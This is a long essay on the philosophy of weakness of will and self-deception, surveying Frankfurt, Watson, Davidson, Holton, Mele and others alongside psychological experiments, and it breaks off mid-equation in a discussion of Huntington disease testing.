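Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*) describes three addicts. All three have the same physiological condition, and none can resist his periodic desire for the drug. The first hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same two desires and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which one moves him. The third is delighted to be addicted, and would try to restore his craving if it started to fade.

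The unwilling addict has a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular desire should lead to action. Someone can have a second-order desire without having a volition of this kind. A physician who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. He might even arrange beforehand that he couldn't get any. The smoker's wish not to want cigarettes could be a volition, or it could be more like the physician's curiosity. If it is curiosity, the smoker would like to know what life is like without the craving but has no view about whether he should smoke tonight.

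According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict takes the drug against his will. His desire to take it and his desire to refrain are both literally his, but he has sided with the desire to refrain and so made it "more truly his own". The willing addict, in Frankfurt's view, takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, although he couldn't have refrained. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that two theories of responsibility treat these cases differently. The two men are alike if responsibility depends on control, since neither has any, but they differ if it depends on whether an action expresses the person's self.

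A reader who thinks like Becker may reply that the first addict wants the drug more than he wants to refrain, and that his self-hatred is one of the drawbacks he accepts to get it. Frankfurt partly avoids this objection by stipulating that the craving is irresistible, so the man's giving in doesn't show how much he minds taking the drug. The smoker can probably resist his craving, since he has tried to quit four times and presumably held out for a while each time. This makes it harder to treat tonight's cigarette as something that merely happens to him.

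Another difficulty is that a second-order volition is just another desire, so the addict could ask whether he wants to have it, then whether he wants to want that, and so on. Frankfurt accepts that the series has no theoretical limit but thinks a person can end it without being arbitrary. His example is a man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want that, the man can properly answer that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire.

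Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, calls this reply lame unless commitment is enough by itself. Adding higher-order desires to a conflict only adds more competing desires, and a person might care as little about which of them wins as the wanton cares about his cravings. If commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. When they decide what to do, they usually ask which course is most worth taking rather than which of their desires they would like to act on. Frankfurt allows that someone may form a second-order volition capriciously, and that people can be ambivalent or deceive themselves about second-order desires just as they can about first-order ones.

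### What a person most values

Watson explains the addict's conflict differently, by distinguishing two meanings of "what one most wants". It can mean the object of one's strongest desire or the thing one most values. He takes the distinction from Plato, who held that reason is a source of motivation because to judge a thing good is already to want it, whereas for David Hume reason only works out how to get what a person already desires. Appetites and passions arise whatever the person judges to be good, so they can conflict with the desires that come from reason.

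He illustrates the distinction with a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. In his view, they attach no value at all to what they desire, not even a value that other considerations outweigh. A reader who insists that the player must see some merit in the injury, or he wouldn't want to inflict it, has gone back to a single scale of wanting, on which an addict most wants whatever he ends up taking.

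Most conflicts are less extreme, and the smoker's is closer to that of two men who each give up sex. One thinks celibacy is the more fulfilling life but admits that he is losing something. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and doesn't believe he is losing anything. Watson adds that many people would feel a loss if capsules ended hunger and replaced meals, since they value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. He says much the same of smoking, which seems a filthy habit to anyone who has never craved tobacco. We could therefore ask the smoker whether he would miss anything if a pill painlessly removed his craving. If he would, he values smoking to some extent, even if he values his lungs more. If he would feel only relief, he has been smoking mainly to get rid of an urge.

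Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that he would state "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". Observers must still rely on what the person says and decide which moments qualify. Watson acknowledges that some desires colour a person's judgment while they last. He also warns against confusing values with upbringing. Someone may feel guilty about divorcing or moving away from his family while seeing no good reason not to do it. Such guilt can look like a value, but Watson treats it as another motive that arises independently of judgment.

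Watson avoids the regress by arguing that a person can reject some of his values only from the standpoint of his other values, so he can never reject them all at once. Neither Watson nor Frankfurt has a good answer to where a person's values come from. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson notes that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly, and he admits in a footnote that the objection applies to his own essay too.

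### Whether anyone freely acts against his judgment

The philosopher R. M. Hare denied that a person can freely do one thing while sincerely judging that he ought to do another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his reasoning. A judgment about what one ought to do is meant to guide conduct. It can do this only if it entails an answer to "What shall I do?", and only a command to oneself, "Let me do that", is an answer. Sincerely assenting to that command means carrying it out when the time comes, if one can. So anyone who could have done a thing but did something else didn't sincerely judge that he ought to do it.

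Hare had two explanations for apparent exceptions. Some people are powerless, like Medea, whose passions overwhelm her. Others use "ought" in inverted commas, to report what most people would say they ought to do. J. L. Austin gave an example that seems to fit neither explanation. At a college dinner, he is served an ice-cream bombe divided into one segment for each diner. He is tempted to take two segments and does so, perhaps against his principles, but he doesn't snatch them or wolf them down. Austin says that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

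A defender of Hare can insist that if Austin calmly takes two segments, he thinks it best, all in all, to take two. But nothing Austin did could count against this, because Hare makes acting on a judgment part of what it means to hold it sincerely. Calling the smoker insincere in this sense only repeats that he can abstain and doesn't. Hare tied judgment so closely to action because he argued that, without some such tie, doing what one thinks worst would be no odder than judging one stone the roundest and picking up another, and people do find it odder.

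Donald Davidson (1969), in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, tried to keep the tie and allow for weakness as well. He accepted two principles:

P1. If someone wants to do *a* more than he wants to do *b*, and believes he is free to do either, he will intentionally do *a* if he intentionally does either.

P2. If someone judges that it would be better to do a than b, he wants to do a more than b.

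Together these principles imply that nobody intentionally does b while judging a better. Davidson makes room for weakness of will by distinguishing two judgments. "All things considered, a is better" means that a given set of reasons, taken together, favours a. "a is better" is an outright conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the first judgment to a detective's thought that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard, before he has concluded that Mustard did it. The weak-willed person likewise judges that a is better all things considered, but doesn't conclude outright that it is. As Tenenbaum explains, he even accepts outright that b is better. He doesn't contradict himself, but he breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which tells people to do what they judge best on all the available reasons. He has some reason for what he does, but not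 one he considers adequate, so he can't fully make sense of his action.

Davidson recommended studying cases in which morality doesn't favor restraint. In his own example, a man lying in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, on balance, it would be better to stay in bed, but he wearily gets up and brushes them. He follows his sense of what he ought to do, against his own judgment that the more comfortable choice is better. If he is weak-willed, then weakness of will doesn't always mean choosing pleasure over duty.

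Michael Bratman replied to Davidson with the case of Sam, who is depressed and halfway through a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam says he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. If we take Sam at his word, he has concluded outright that abstaining is best and acted against that conclusion, which Davidson's principles rule out. To keep those principles, a defender of Davidson would have to say that Sam has only summed up the reasons, and so, like Hare, would be correcting a man's account of his own mind.

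People also rely on this principle in everyday life. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* presents the puzzle as a clash between the rule people use to predict one another, that someone will try to do what he judges better, and the apparent fact that weak-willed people don't. Philosophers who follow Bratman loosen the rule. Alfred Mele, for example, holds that a reward close at hand can motivate a person out of all proportion to how much he values it. But if desires can overpower judgment like this, it is hard to distinguish weakness from compulsion. Watson later argued that we call people weak, rather than compelled, when they are overcome by a desire they ought to have been able to resist. Whether the smoker is weak or compelled then depends partly on how much resistance observers think they can demand of him.

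### A judgment that changes under temptation

Levy (2011), in *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'*, argues that the puzzle rests on a wrong description of people who give in to temptation. He thinks they usually act on their judgment, but their judgment has shifted. His evidence comes from experiments on ego depletion, in which exerting self-control supposedly uses it up. In one, dieters who had first done a task requiring self-control ate more ice cream in what they thought was a flavour test than other dieters did, and more than non-dieters who had done the same task. So the effort seems to have weakened the dieters' resolutions without making people in general hungrier for ice cream.

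In other experiments, which bear more directly on judgment, people tired in this way chose fewer highbrow films even when choosing for a later day. A film several days away is little immediate temptation, so Levy infers that their opinion of what was worth watching had changed. Tired people were also more easily persuaded than others by weak arguments against their own views, though strong arguments persuaded both groups equally. He suggests that a tempted person has an argument for giving in, perhaps only that the thing is pleasant, and that a tired person accepts it because rebutting it takes effort.

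According to Levy, a weak-willed shift in judgment is brief and followed by regret, whereas an ordinary change of mind lasts and usually comes from deliberation. This criterion fits a dieter who lapses once a week better than a man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day. If each cigarette needs a shift in judgment, his judgment shifts more than once an hour while he is awake.

The evidence also has weaknesses. Levy infers from the untired group's choices that the participants preferred highbrow films in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing doubt about the whole ego-depletion model. Levy also concedes that if tempted people only make an exception for the present occasion, as Ainslie believes, their behaviour supports neither Levy's account nor the view that desire overpowers judgment. But the idea of a shift in judgment doesn't depend on these experiments, since Watson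 had already described desires that colour what a person thinks good.

Levy must also explain why people, including the addicts Bernheim and Rangel relied on, say they know perfectly well they are doing wrong while they do it. He answers that a person can know something without having it in mind at the time, and that people are poor judges of their own mental states. This would explain most such remarks, but it is harder to apply to an addict who says aloud, as he lights up, that he is making a mistake.

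### Giving up a resolution

In 1999, Richard Holton proposed that the central cases of weakness of will are failures to act on one's intentions, a thesis that *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) examines. He was thinking mainly of resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand contrary inclinations they expect to have. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* quotes his later definition of weakness as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat.

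Suppose that on Monday someone expects to feel lazy on Tuesday, so he resolves in advance to run five miles that day. On Holton's account, he isn't weak-willed if he stays at home because he broke a leg that morning. He is weak-willed if he stays at home because he feels lazy, even if he has persuaded himself by Tuesday evening that a rest would be better. A reader who thinks he has honestly changed his mind will reject this verdict, and Holton can only reply that the change was unreasonable.

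Holton imagines a man who resolves to go without water for two days to find out what it feels like. If he gives in and drinks, he has failed at something, but Alison McIntyre argues that carrying on would be far less rational. So an observer who calls someone weak in Holton's sense must judge that he should have kept his resolution, and a record of broken resolutions isn't enough to show that. McIntyre also thinks that a person who breaks a resolution while admitting it was right usually does better than one who invents an excuse. On a strict reading of the traditional view, only the person who admits the resolution was right would be irrational.

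Some critics doubt Holton's view that the basic failure is a broken resolution. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) treats action against one's judgment as primary and a broken resolution as an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. Holton also thought that a resolution includes two intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation change the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily. Holton and May concluded from experiments, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, that the ordinary notion of weakness of will has no single defining feature.

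Addiction may not fit either definition. Nick Heather argues that addicts typically act against both their present judgment and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden replies that addicts often take drugs out of habit, with little pleasure, after trying to abstain with enough effort to succeed at most other tasks. If Henden is right, the drinker and the greedy diner are poor models for some smokers. Holton later worked on craving with the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, using laboratory evidence.

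### When the judgment is worse than the act

Nearly all these philosophers assume that if a person's considered judgment conflicts with what he does, the judgment is the better guide to what he wants. The best-known counterexample comes from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn has been helping Jim, a runaway slave, and believes this wrongs Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when two armed men question him, he lies to protect Jim. Then he reproaches himself for lacking the courage to do right. Jonathan Bennett brought the case into philosophy in 1974.

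Most readers think that Huck did well, and that protecting Jim expressed something in him better than his principles. If so, it is hard to believe that his calm statement of those principles shows what he most wants. A defender of Watson might say that Huck values friendship above property but can't put it into words, but then a person's values would no longer be the ones he can state. Someone who disagrees with most readers can say that Huck was lucky, because passing sympathy happened to lead him to do the right thing.

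In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia, because he acts rightly against a mistaken judgment. They hold that an action reflects more on a person the deeper its motives are and the better they fit with his other deep beliefs and desires. By that test, Huck's sympathy for Jim is more than a passing feeling, since it has grown throughout the journey and connects with much else he feels and notices. His belief about property is one attitude among many. An act against judgment can therefore express what someone cares about more.

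Arpaly made a related argument in 2000 about a woman called Emily, who has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme, she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. Whenever she reviews her decision, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should persevere. But her talents don't suit the subject, and the students who thrive are unlike her. Arpaly thinks that if Emily quits one day on impulse, she acts rationally, even though Emily can't see why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the traditional reply that Emily still reasons badly, because she ignores her own conclusion. Even if that is right, her sadness may have been better evidence of what she wanted than her plan was.

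Yao, in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, raises the further possibility that a person can be strong-willed in acting against his best judgment. If so, it would be wrong to assume that resolve can only support that judgment.

These cases have their own weakness, since readers already approve of what Huck and Emily do. If Huck instead judged that he ought to report a friend who robs widows, and couldn't bring himself to do it, his loyalty might be just as deep and as well connected with the rest of him. But far fewer readers would be tempted to say that it shows the real Huck. If approval is influencing their verdict, the original case is better evidence of what readers think Huck should do than of what he wants.

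### A thousand small steps

In procrastination, by contrast, a person may defeat his own purpose without ever acting against it. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never move down. Each step seems to earn him money without adding pain. At the top setting he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to zero.

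Quinn's self-torturer has circular preferences. He prefers each setting, with the money, to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last. He isn't impatient, and each week he chooses whichever of the two settings in front of him seems better. Quinn argues that no single step need be foolish, although the whole sequence is a disaster. A sceptic may answer that a thousand steps can't produce agony unless some of them hurt, however slightly, so at some point another $10,000 must be a bad bargain. Even if this is right, the man can't find that point by comparing one setting with the next. Quinn advises him to choose a reasonable stopping place in advance and keep to it, even though another step will look attractive when he gets there.

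Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to procrastination in *Understanding Procrastination* (2007). Putting off a long task for one more day often makes almost no difference, and this stays true each day until it is too late to finish. Sergio Tenenbaum has similarly argued that large projects are vague. A person who means to write a book doesn't have to write at any particular moment, so he can fail to pursue the project without failing at any one moment.

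The student has forty-two mornings before her chapter is due. Early in that period, spending one morning cleaning the kitchen instead of writing makes a barely noticeable difference to the chapter, so it may be quite sensible. Somebody who watched only that morning would have no evidence either way about whether she wanted the chapter. The comparison fails near the deadline, when each lost morning matters. If she is still cleaning with three days left, we need another explanation for her behavior.

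The smoker smokes about 7,300 cigarettes a year. In the worked example, none of them was worth smoking once he counted the harm in full. But if one cigarette does him no noticeable harm and thousands do, each may be worth smoking even though the year's supply isn't. He could then ruin his health without having present bias. A sophisticated smoker with present bias would pay to prevent a single cigarette tomorrow, whereas a smoker like Quinn's man would pay only to prevent a long run of them.

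### What follows for the smoker and the student

For Frankfurt, the smoker really wants to quit if he has sided with his desire to abstain. If he hasn't, he only wishes he were different. The student may be divided even at the higher level, between wanting the chapter to motivate her and wanting to be free of her parents' plan, in which case she has no settled will about it. Watson would ask what each of them could defend when calm. The smoker would probably choose his health. The student might find that she can defend the degree, or that she only feels guilty about it, which wouldn't show that she values it. The two philosophers disagree about whether a person makes a desire his own by taking sides among his desires or by judging what is worth doing.

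Hare, Davidson and Bratman differ over how closely a sincere judgment binds a person to act. Hare would say that if the smoker can abstain, he doesn't sincerely judge that he ought to, and is repeating his doctor's opinion when he says so. He would say the same of the student, who repeats her parents' opinion. Davidson would accept that the smoker can see that the reasons favour abstaining, and the student that they favour writing. But by his second principle, the smoker wants the cigarette more as he lights up. Bratman would accept that the smoker and the student can each conclude outright what they should do and still act against that conclusion.

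On Levy's account, for a few minutes at a time the smoker thinks a cigarette is best, and until about noon the student thinks the kitchen is more urgent than writing. Levy counts these shifts as failures of control, so he takes their settled judgments to show what they want. Holton would call the smoker weak if the smoker unreasonably abandoned a resolution to resist this craving. He might not call the student weak, since meaning to write isn't the same as resolving to write despite expected reluctance. Neither verdict settles what the smoker or the student wants without the further claim that the earlier state of mind has more authority than the later one.

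Arpaly and Schroeder deny that judgment has any such privilege, and their test could give different results for the smoker and the student. The smoker's craving is strong but seems to have little to do with the rest of his life, so he probably cares more about quitting. The student's reluctance may fit with much else about her, as Emily's did, and if so, it is evidence that she doesn't want the degree. Andreou and Tenenbaum could accept that both sincerely want their long-term goals, because they think someone can fail to reach a goal without choosing against it at any particular moment. But a student who had never wanted the degree could spend her mornings the same way.

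## What the self-deceiver wants: arguments and experiments

Watson looks for a person's values in what he would say when he is calm and not deceiving himself. The owner of the furniture shop is calm when he says that his business is sound, but he may well be deceiving himself. Suppose that the shop is losing money and that he isn't simply lying to his staff. He might want the business to be sound, and let that wish bias how he interprets the evidence. He might want to believe that it is sound, whatever the truth. He might want his wife and his creditors to believe it, and be more persuasive because he believes it himself. Or he might only want to avoid the dread he feels when he sees the bank's envelope. He could easily want all four at once, so the dispute is about which of these wants leads him to keep the letters in the drawer.

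### Lying to oneself

The traditional approach treats self-deception as lying to oneself. A liar knows the truth and intends somebody else to believe the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two paradoxes that arise when the liar and the victim are the same person. The static paradox concerns that person's state of mind. If a shop owner deceives himself into thinking his failing shop is sound, he must believe both that it is failing, as the liar, and that it is sound, as the victim, at the same time. The dynamic paradox concerns how he gets into that state. He has to carry out a plan to mislead himself, but the plan can't work if he knows about it. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible.

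The static paradox is the milder of the two, because someone can hold two contradictory beliefs without considering them together. Davidson explained self-deception by supposing a boundary in the mind that keeps them apart. The owner's belief that the shop is failing distresses him, which gives him a motive to believe the opposite. So he deliberately dwells on a good week in June and ignores the letters. The unwelcome belief sustains the welcome one, and the boundary stops him from comparing them. Other philosophers go further and treat the deceiving part of the mind as an agent with its own beliefs and plans.

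In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) objects that if one part of a man misleads another, the man hasn't deceived himself. Some philosophers avoid dividing the mind by separating the liar from the victim in time. A man who dreads a dull meeting writes the wrong hour in his diary, forgets that he did so, and later misses the meeting in good faith. He never holds contradictory beliefs and never has to hide a plan from himself while carrying it out. But the owner doesn't need months to forget, since he can take in a letter from the bank and tell his wife the same evening that all is well.

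### Bias without a plan

Alfred Mele does without both the plan and the hidden belief. On his account, a person enters self-deception if he meets six conditions:

1. The belief that he acquires is false.
2. His motives bias how he treats the evidence that bears on it.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the ordinary way rather than by some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence he has supports the opposite belief better.
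5. He consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the opposite is true.
6. He reaches the belief by reflection that he considers critical and properly directed, and he is wrong about that.

Mele means the conditions to be jointly sufficient for self-deception, and he added the last two in reply to critics. The owner could meet all of them without ever believing that the shop was failing. He wants the shop to be sound, so he counts June as typical and the rest of the year as bad luck.

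José Bermúdez objects that many strong wishes don't distort people's beliefs, and that an intention to deceive oneself would explain why only some do. Mele answers that people guard against whichever error would be worse for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and hopes that exploited farmers don't produce it. He would lose a lot by giving it up needlessly, so he demands a lot of evidence before he will believe that they do. If Josh worked for a fair-trade organisation, he would lose his credibility by being wrong about his own chocolate, so he would be more alert to evidence of exploitation, even though he loved the chocolate just as much. Bermúdez replies that people don't always deceive themselves even when doing so would guard against the worse error. Mele's defenders point out that Bermúdez can't explain why people form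 the intention to deceive themselves in some cases and not in others.

Mele's critics also complain that his self-deceivers are too comfortable. Ellen, another example in the encyclopedia, says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results. She hurries away when her teacher wants to talk about them, and feels a pit in her stomach when she gets an email about her performance. Critics such as Robert Audi infer that she knows she is failing. Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough to cause all this, and his fifth condition now requires one. He says the same of Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who believes that she doesn't have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters to her family. She might do this if she thought there was a significant chance that she was ill.

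If Ellen does know, she may not be deceived at all. Some philosophers think such people merely avoid thinking about something they believe, which John Longeway called escapism. Eric Funkhouser proposed that they are wrong about their own beliefs, and only think they believe the welcome thing. He has also suggested that in the deepest conflicts there is no fact about whether they believe the welcome thing or the unwelcome one. If that is true of the owner, the question of whether he "really knows" has no answer that observers could use to work out what he wants.

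### A wish about the shop or a wish about his mind

Dana Nelkin and Funkhouser both hold that a desire to believe motivates the self-deceiver. Pedrini's *What Does the Self-Deceiver Want?* (2012) discusses Funkhouser's example of Nicole, whose husband Tony is probably having an affair with her best friend, Rachel. Friends report seeing his car outside Rachel's house on evenings when he says he is out with other people. Nicole insists that he is faithful, and takes a longer route to avoid driving past the house. According to Funkhouser, someone who cared chiefly about the facts wouldn't take the detour. Nicole wants to be in a certain state of mind, and may or may not also want the world to match it.

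Pedrini agrees that Nicole wants to believe Tony is faithful but thinks she wants this only because she wants him to be faithful. Pedrini points to how hard self-deceivers work to defend their beliefs. They ring their friends at night to explain why an unhappy marriage is happy, and they weigh the evidence against their beliefs and find reasons to dismiss it. Somebody who wanted only a pleasant state of mind wouldn't need to do this. Pedrini contrasts them with a person who takes a drug to feel like a brilliant mathematician for an evening. He may not care at all about being one, and he doesn't gather evidence of his talent.

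The owner would satisfy Pedrini if he told his wife that furniture always sells badly in spring and that the bank sends such letters to everyone. But his use of these arguments doesn't quite prove her point. A man can't usually believe something just by deciding to, so even one who cared only about his peace of mind would need arguments to convince himself. Offering the owner a drug that would make him certain of the shop's success wouldn't settle the question either, because he might refuse it out of concern for the shop or because the offer reminds him that the belief would be false.

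Pedrini's account has more trouble with people who believe what they don't want to be true, which philosophers call twisted self-deception. A jealous husband, for example, decides on flimsy evidence that his wife is unfaithful. He doesn't want her to be unfaithful, so his belief can't come from wanting it to be true. Nelkin and Funkhouser can say that he wants to believe it, perhaps because suspicion keeps him watchful. Mele would say that he dreads being made a fool of, so wrongly trusting her seems worse to him than wrongly suspecting her. Pedrini considers it unsettled whether such cases are evidence of a desire to believe, and she widens "desire" to "want or interest" so that her account might cover them.

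### Believing it in order to be believed

The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel explain self-deception by its effect on other people. Someone who lies knowingly has to keep track of two stories and may give himself away by looking nervous, while someone who believes his own story avoids both problems. An animal living alone would gain little from misjudging its surroundings, but one that competes with its own kind can gain if the mistake makes it more convincing. On this view, the owner believes in the shop because believing in it helps him persuade his bank manager.

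Economists have tested the idea by giving people an intelligence test and telling a random half of them that they could later earn money by convincing a stranger that they had done well. That half became more overconfident about their results than the rest. This supports the claim that a reason to persuade can inflate belief. But an explanation of why people evolved a capacity doesn't establish what a particular person wants when using it. Someone could have inherited a talent for self-deception from ancestors who needed to bluff, and now use it when alone at night to get to sleep.

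Krstić bases a definition on this gap between purpose and awareness. Some women in Renaissance Venice put belladonna in their eyes to widen their pupils and look more beautiful. According to Krstić, wide pupils attract people because they are a sign of sexual interest, so the women were sending a false signal. They wanted to be attractive and had no idea that they were misleading anyone, but he still counts this as deception. Similarly, a person deceives himself when a desire, emotion or interest leads him to behave in a way whose function is to mislead, and the behaviour does mislead him. He may know that blaming his boss for his failures makes him feel better without knowing that this is because he has misled himself.

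This avoids both paradoxes, because no plan is needed. It also lets Krstić object to Mele, who gives the example of Sid, a student in love with his classmate Roz. When Roz refuses to go out with him and mentions her boyfriend, Sid concludes that she is playing hard to get. Krstić says that if Sid is merely misreading the evidence, he has made a mistake, and nobody deceives by mistake. Mele could answer that a motivated mistake is all anyone has ever meant by self-deception. Krstić's own definition depends on knowing a behaviour's function, by which he means the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, recently favoured it. The owner's habit of putting letters in a drawer might persist because it misleads him about the shop or because it takes his mind off it, and Krstić's definition covers only the first possibility.

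A different defence of the traditional view relies on experiments in which people pursue goals unconsciously. In some of these, people who had read words connected with achievement adapted faster than others when the rules of a card-sorting task changed without warning, though they weren't aware of trying harder. Funkhouser and David Barrett took such results to show that a self-deceiver could pursue the goal of misleading himself just as flexibly, keeping track of the truth to avoid it. In a published reply, Paul Doody doubted that the research applies to self-deception. Sorting cards well without noticing one's ambition does indeed differ considerably from hiding a fact from oneself. The research itself is also controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

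### What the unopened accounts can show

All these readings predict that the owner will leave the accounts shut, so observers need to change his circumstances to tell the readings apart. Suppose an accountant tells him that he could save even a failing shop by acting this week. If he wants a sound business above all, he has a strong reason to look, and on Mele's account he should become less biased, since he would now lose the shop by wrongly believing that all is well. If he wants the belief itself, the accountant's advice is no use to him, because accepting it means admitting that the shop may be failing.

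If he were trying to persuade his creditors, he should care less about the belief once he had paid them all off. If he were only avoiding dread, a tranquilliser should let him read the letters. The tranquilliser wouldn't help a man who wanted to keep his belief, since the figures would destroy it however calmly he read them. When his wife raises the matter, an escapist will change the subject, whereas Pedrini's self-deceiver will argue with her.

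None of these tests would be decisive with a real man, who might be too frightened to save his shop even if he wanted that more than anything. Experimenters can control the circumstances better, but they usually have to study beliefs that matter less.

### Voices and cold water

In 1979, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to show that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. They recorded volunteers reading aloud, then played them short clips of their own and other people's voices and asked them to identify the speaker. They also measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal and was generally higher when people heard themselves. Some volunteers failed to identify their own voice, yet their skin conductance still rose as it usually did when they heard themselves. In a second experiment, people who had just been made to fail at a task were more likely to miss their own voice,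 while those who had succeeded were more likely to mistake someone else's voice for their own. Gur and Sackeim concluded that the volunteers had recognised themselves without being aware of it, and had a motive for not being aware.

This is the result that best fits Davidson's divided mind. Mele replies that sweating isn't the same as believing, because the skin can respond to a familiar voice before the person has formed any opinion about whose it is. Douglas and Gibbins reported in 1983 that the voices of acquaintances produced a similar mismatch, and people have little motive to deny knowing an acquaintance. The effect of failure is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that how people feel about themselves affects what they recognise. But Mele's account allows for that too, without a second belief.

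In a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, 38 students held an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it, and then pedalled an exercise bicycle. The experimenters told them that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer life. Half the students heard that people with the healthier type can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and the other half heard that they can bear it for less time. All the students then put an arm back in the water. Twenty-seven of the 38 changed their times in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart.

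Only nine students admitted trying to change their times, and two of them concluded that they had the healthier heart. Of the 29 who denied trying, 20 did. A student can't improve his heart by keeping his arm in the water, so he could gain only good news about it. The shop owner would do something similar if he ordered a new van because the owners of sound businesses order new vans.

The experiment therefore suggests that the students wanted to believe they were healthy, and the denials suggest that such a desire works best when the person doesn't recognise it. Pedrini could accept most of this, since presumably the students wanted the good news because they wanted good hearts. But the results could also be explained without self-deception. A student who already believed he was healthy would expect the second trial to go as it does for healthy people, and expecting pain to be more or less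 bearable can make it so. Some who denied trying may have been embarrassed to admit it. Others may have wanted the experimenter to think them healthy, as Trivers and von Hippel would expect.

### Marks earned with an answer key

In 2011, Zoë Chance, Michael Norton, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely studied people who had cheated. National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* describes how 76 students took a maths test, half of them with the answers printed at the bottom of the sheet. The students then predicted their scores on a longer test, which they knew would have no answers. Those who had seen the answers predicted 81% on average, and the others 72%. On the second test, neither group did better than the other.

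The students might have been bragging to the researchers, so in another version Chance and her colleagues added a reward of as much as $20, which was larger for people who did well on the second test and whose predictions came close to their actual marks. The group with the answers still predicted too high and earned less as a result, which is good evidence that they believed their predictions. This counts against the reading that a self-deceiver knows the truth and only pretends to others, but not against Trivers and von Hippel, who say the belief is sincere.

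It is less clear that the students wanted to believe it. People who see an answer often feel that they knew it all along, so a student might overrate himself through an ordinary error of memory, without any wish to do so. Chance and her colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception inflated their predictions more, which suggests a motive, unless the questionnaire simply picks out overconfident people. In a further version, certificates for good marks raised predictions still higher, but only among those who had seen the answers. The certificate may have flattered them, or they may have taken it as evidence of ability, as people normally do. People evidently don't expect this error, whatever its cause. When 36 other people only imagined taking the tests, they foresaw that the answer key would raise their first score but not that it would raise their expectations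 for the second.

The belief gives way slowly to evidence. Yale Daily News reports that it took another two tests without answers before people's predictions matched their performance. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance and colleagues, 2015) reports that when people then had a second chance to cheat, their predictions rose too high again. The effects were small, with predictions exceeding scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation each time. Someone determined to believe he was brilliant could presumably have held out longer. The shop owner does, but he has arranged not to see the evidence against his belief.

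Other researchers later accused Gino of falsifying data in several papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record the sources of their data, her three co-authors on the 2015 paper state that she was not involved in collecting its data. *The Influence of Self-Control and Social Status on Self-Deception*, by a different group, also found that people who had seen answer hints predicted higher scores than people who hadn't, and higher scores than they later achieved.

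### People who decline to know

Much more is at stake for people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited, incurable brain disorder. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about twenty years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. A blood test can show whether they carry it, and the laboratory charges about $200 to $300. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey analysed data on 1,001 people at risk who hadn't taken the test when they joined a study. About 7% took it over ten years.

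The people who didn't take the test were far too optimistic. Clinicians examined them for signs of the disease and rated how confident they were that each had it. Those who the clinicians were at least 99% sure had the disease put their own risk at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance that they carried the gene. People also acted on their optimism. Those who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't, after adjusting for age, sex and education. People who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who knew they didn't carry it, although one would expect their rate to fall between the two.

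Oster and her colleagues explain this with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to a good future. An untested person chooses a belief about his risk and then has to act in accordance with it. If he believes he is healthy, he enjoys the prospect of health now, but he will plan badly if he turns out to be ill. Once he has been tested, he can't choose his belief any more. For someone who would otherwise believe and act as if he were healthy, the test is worth taking only if

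p(Ω − δ) > C,

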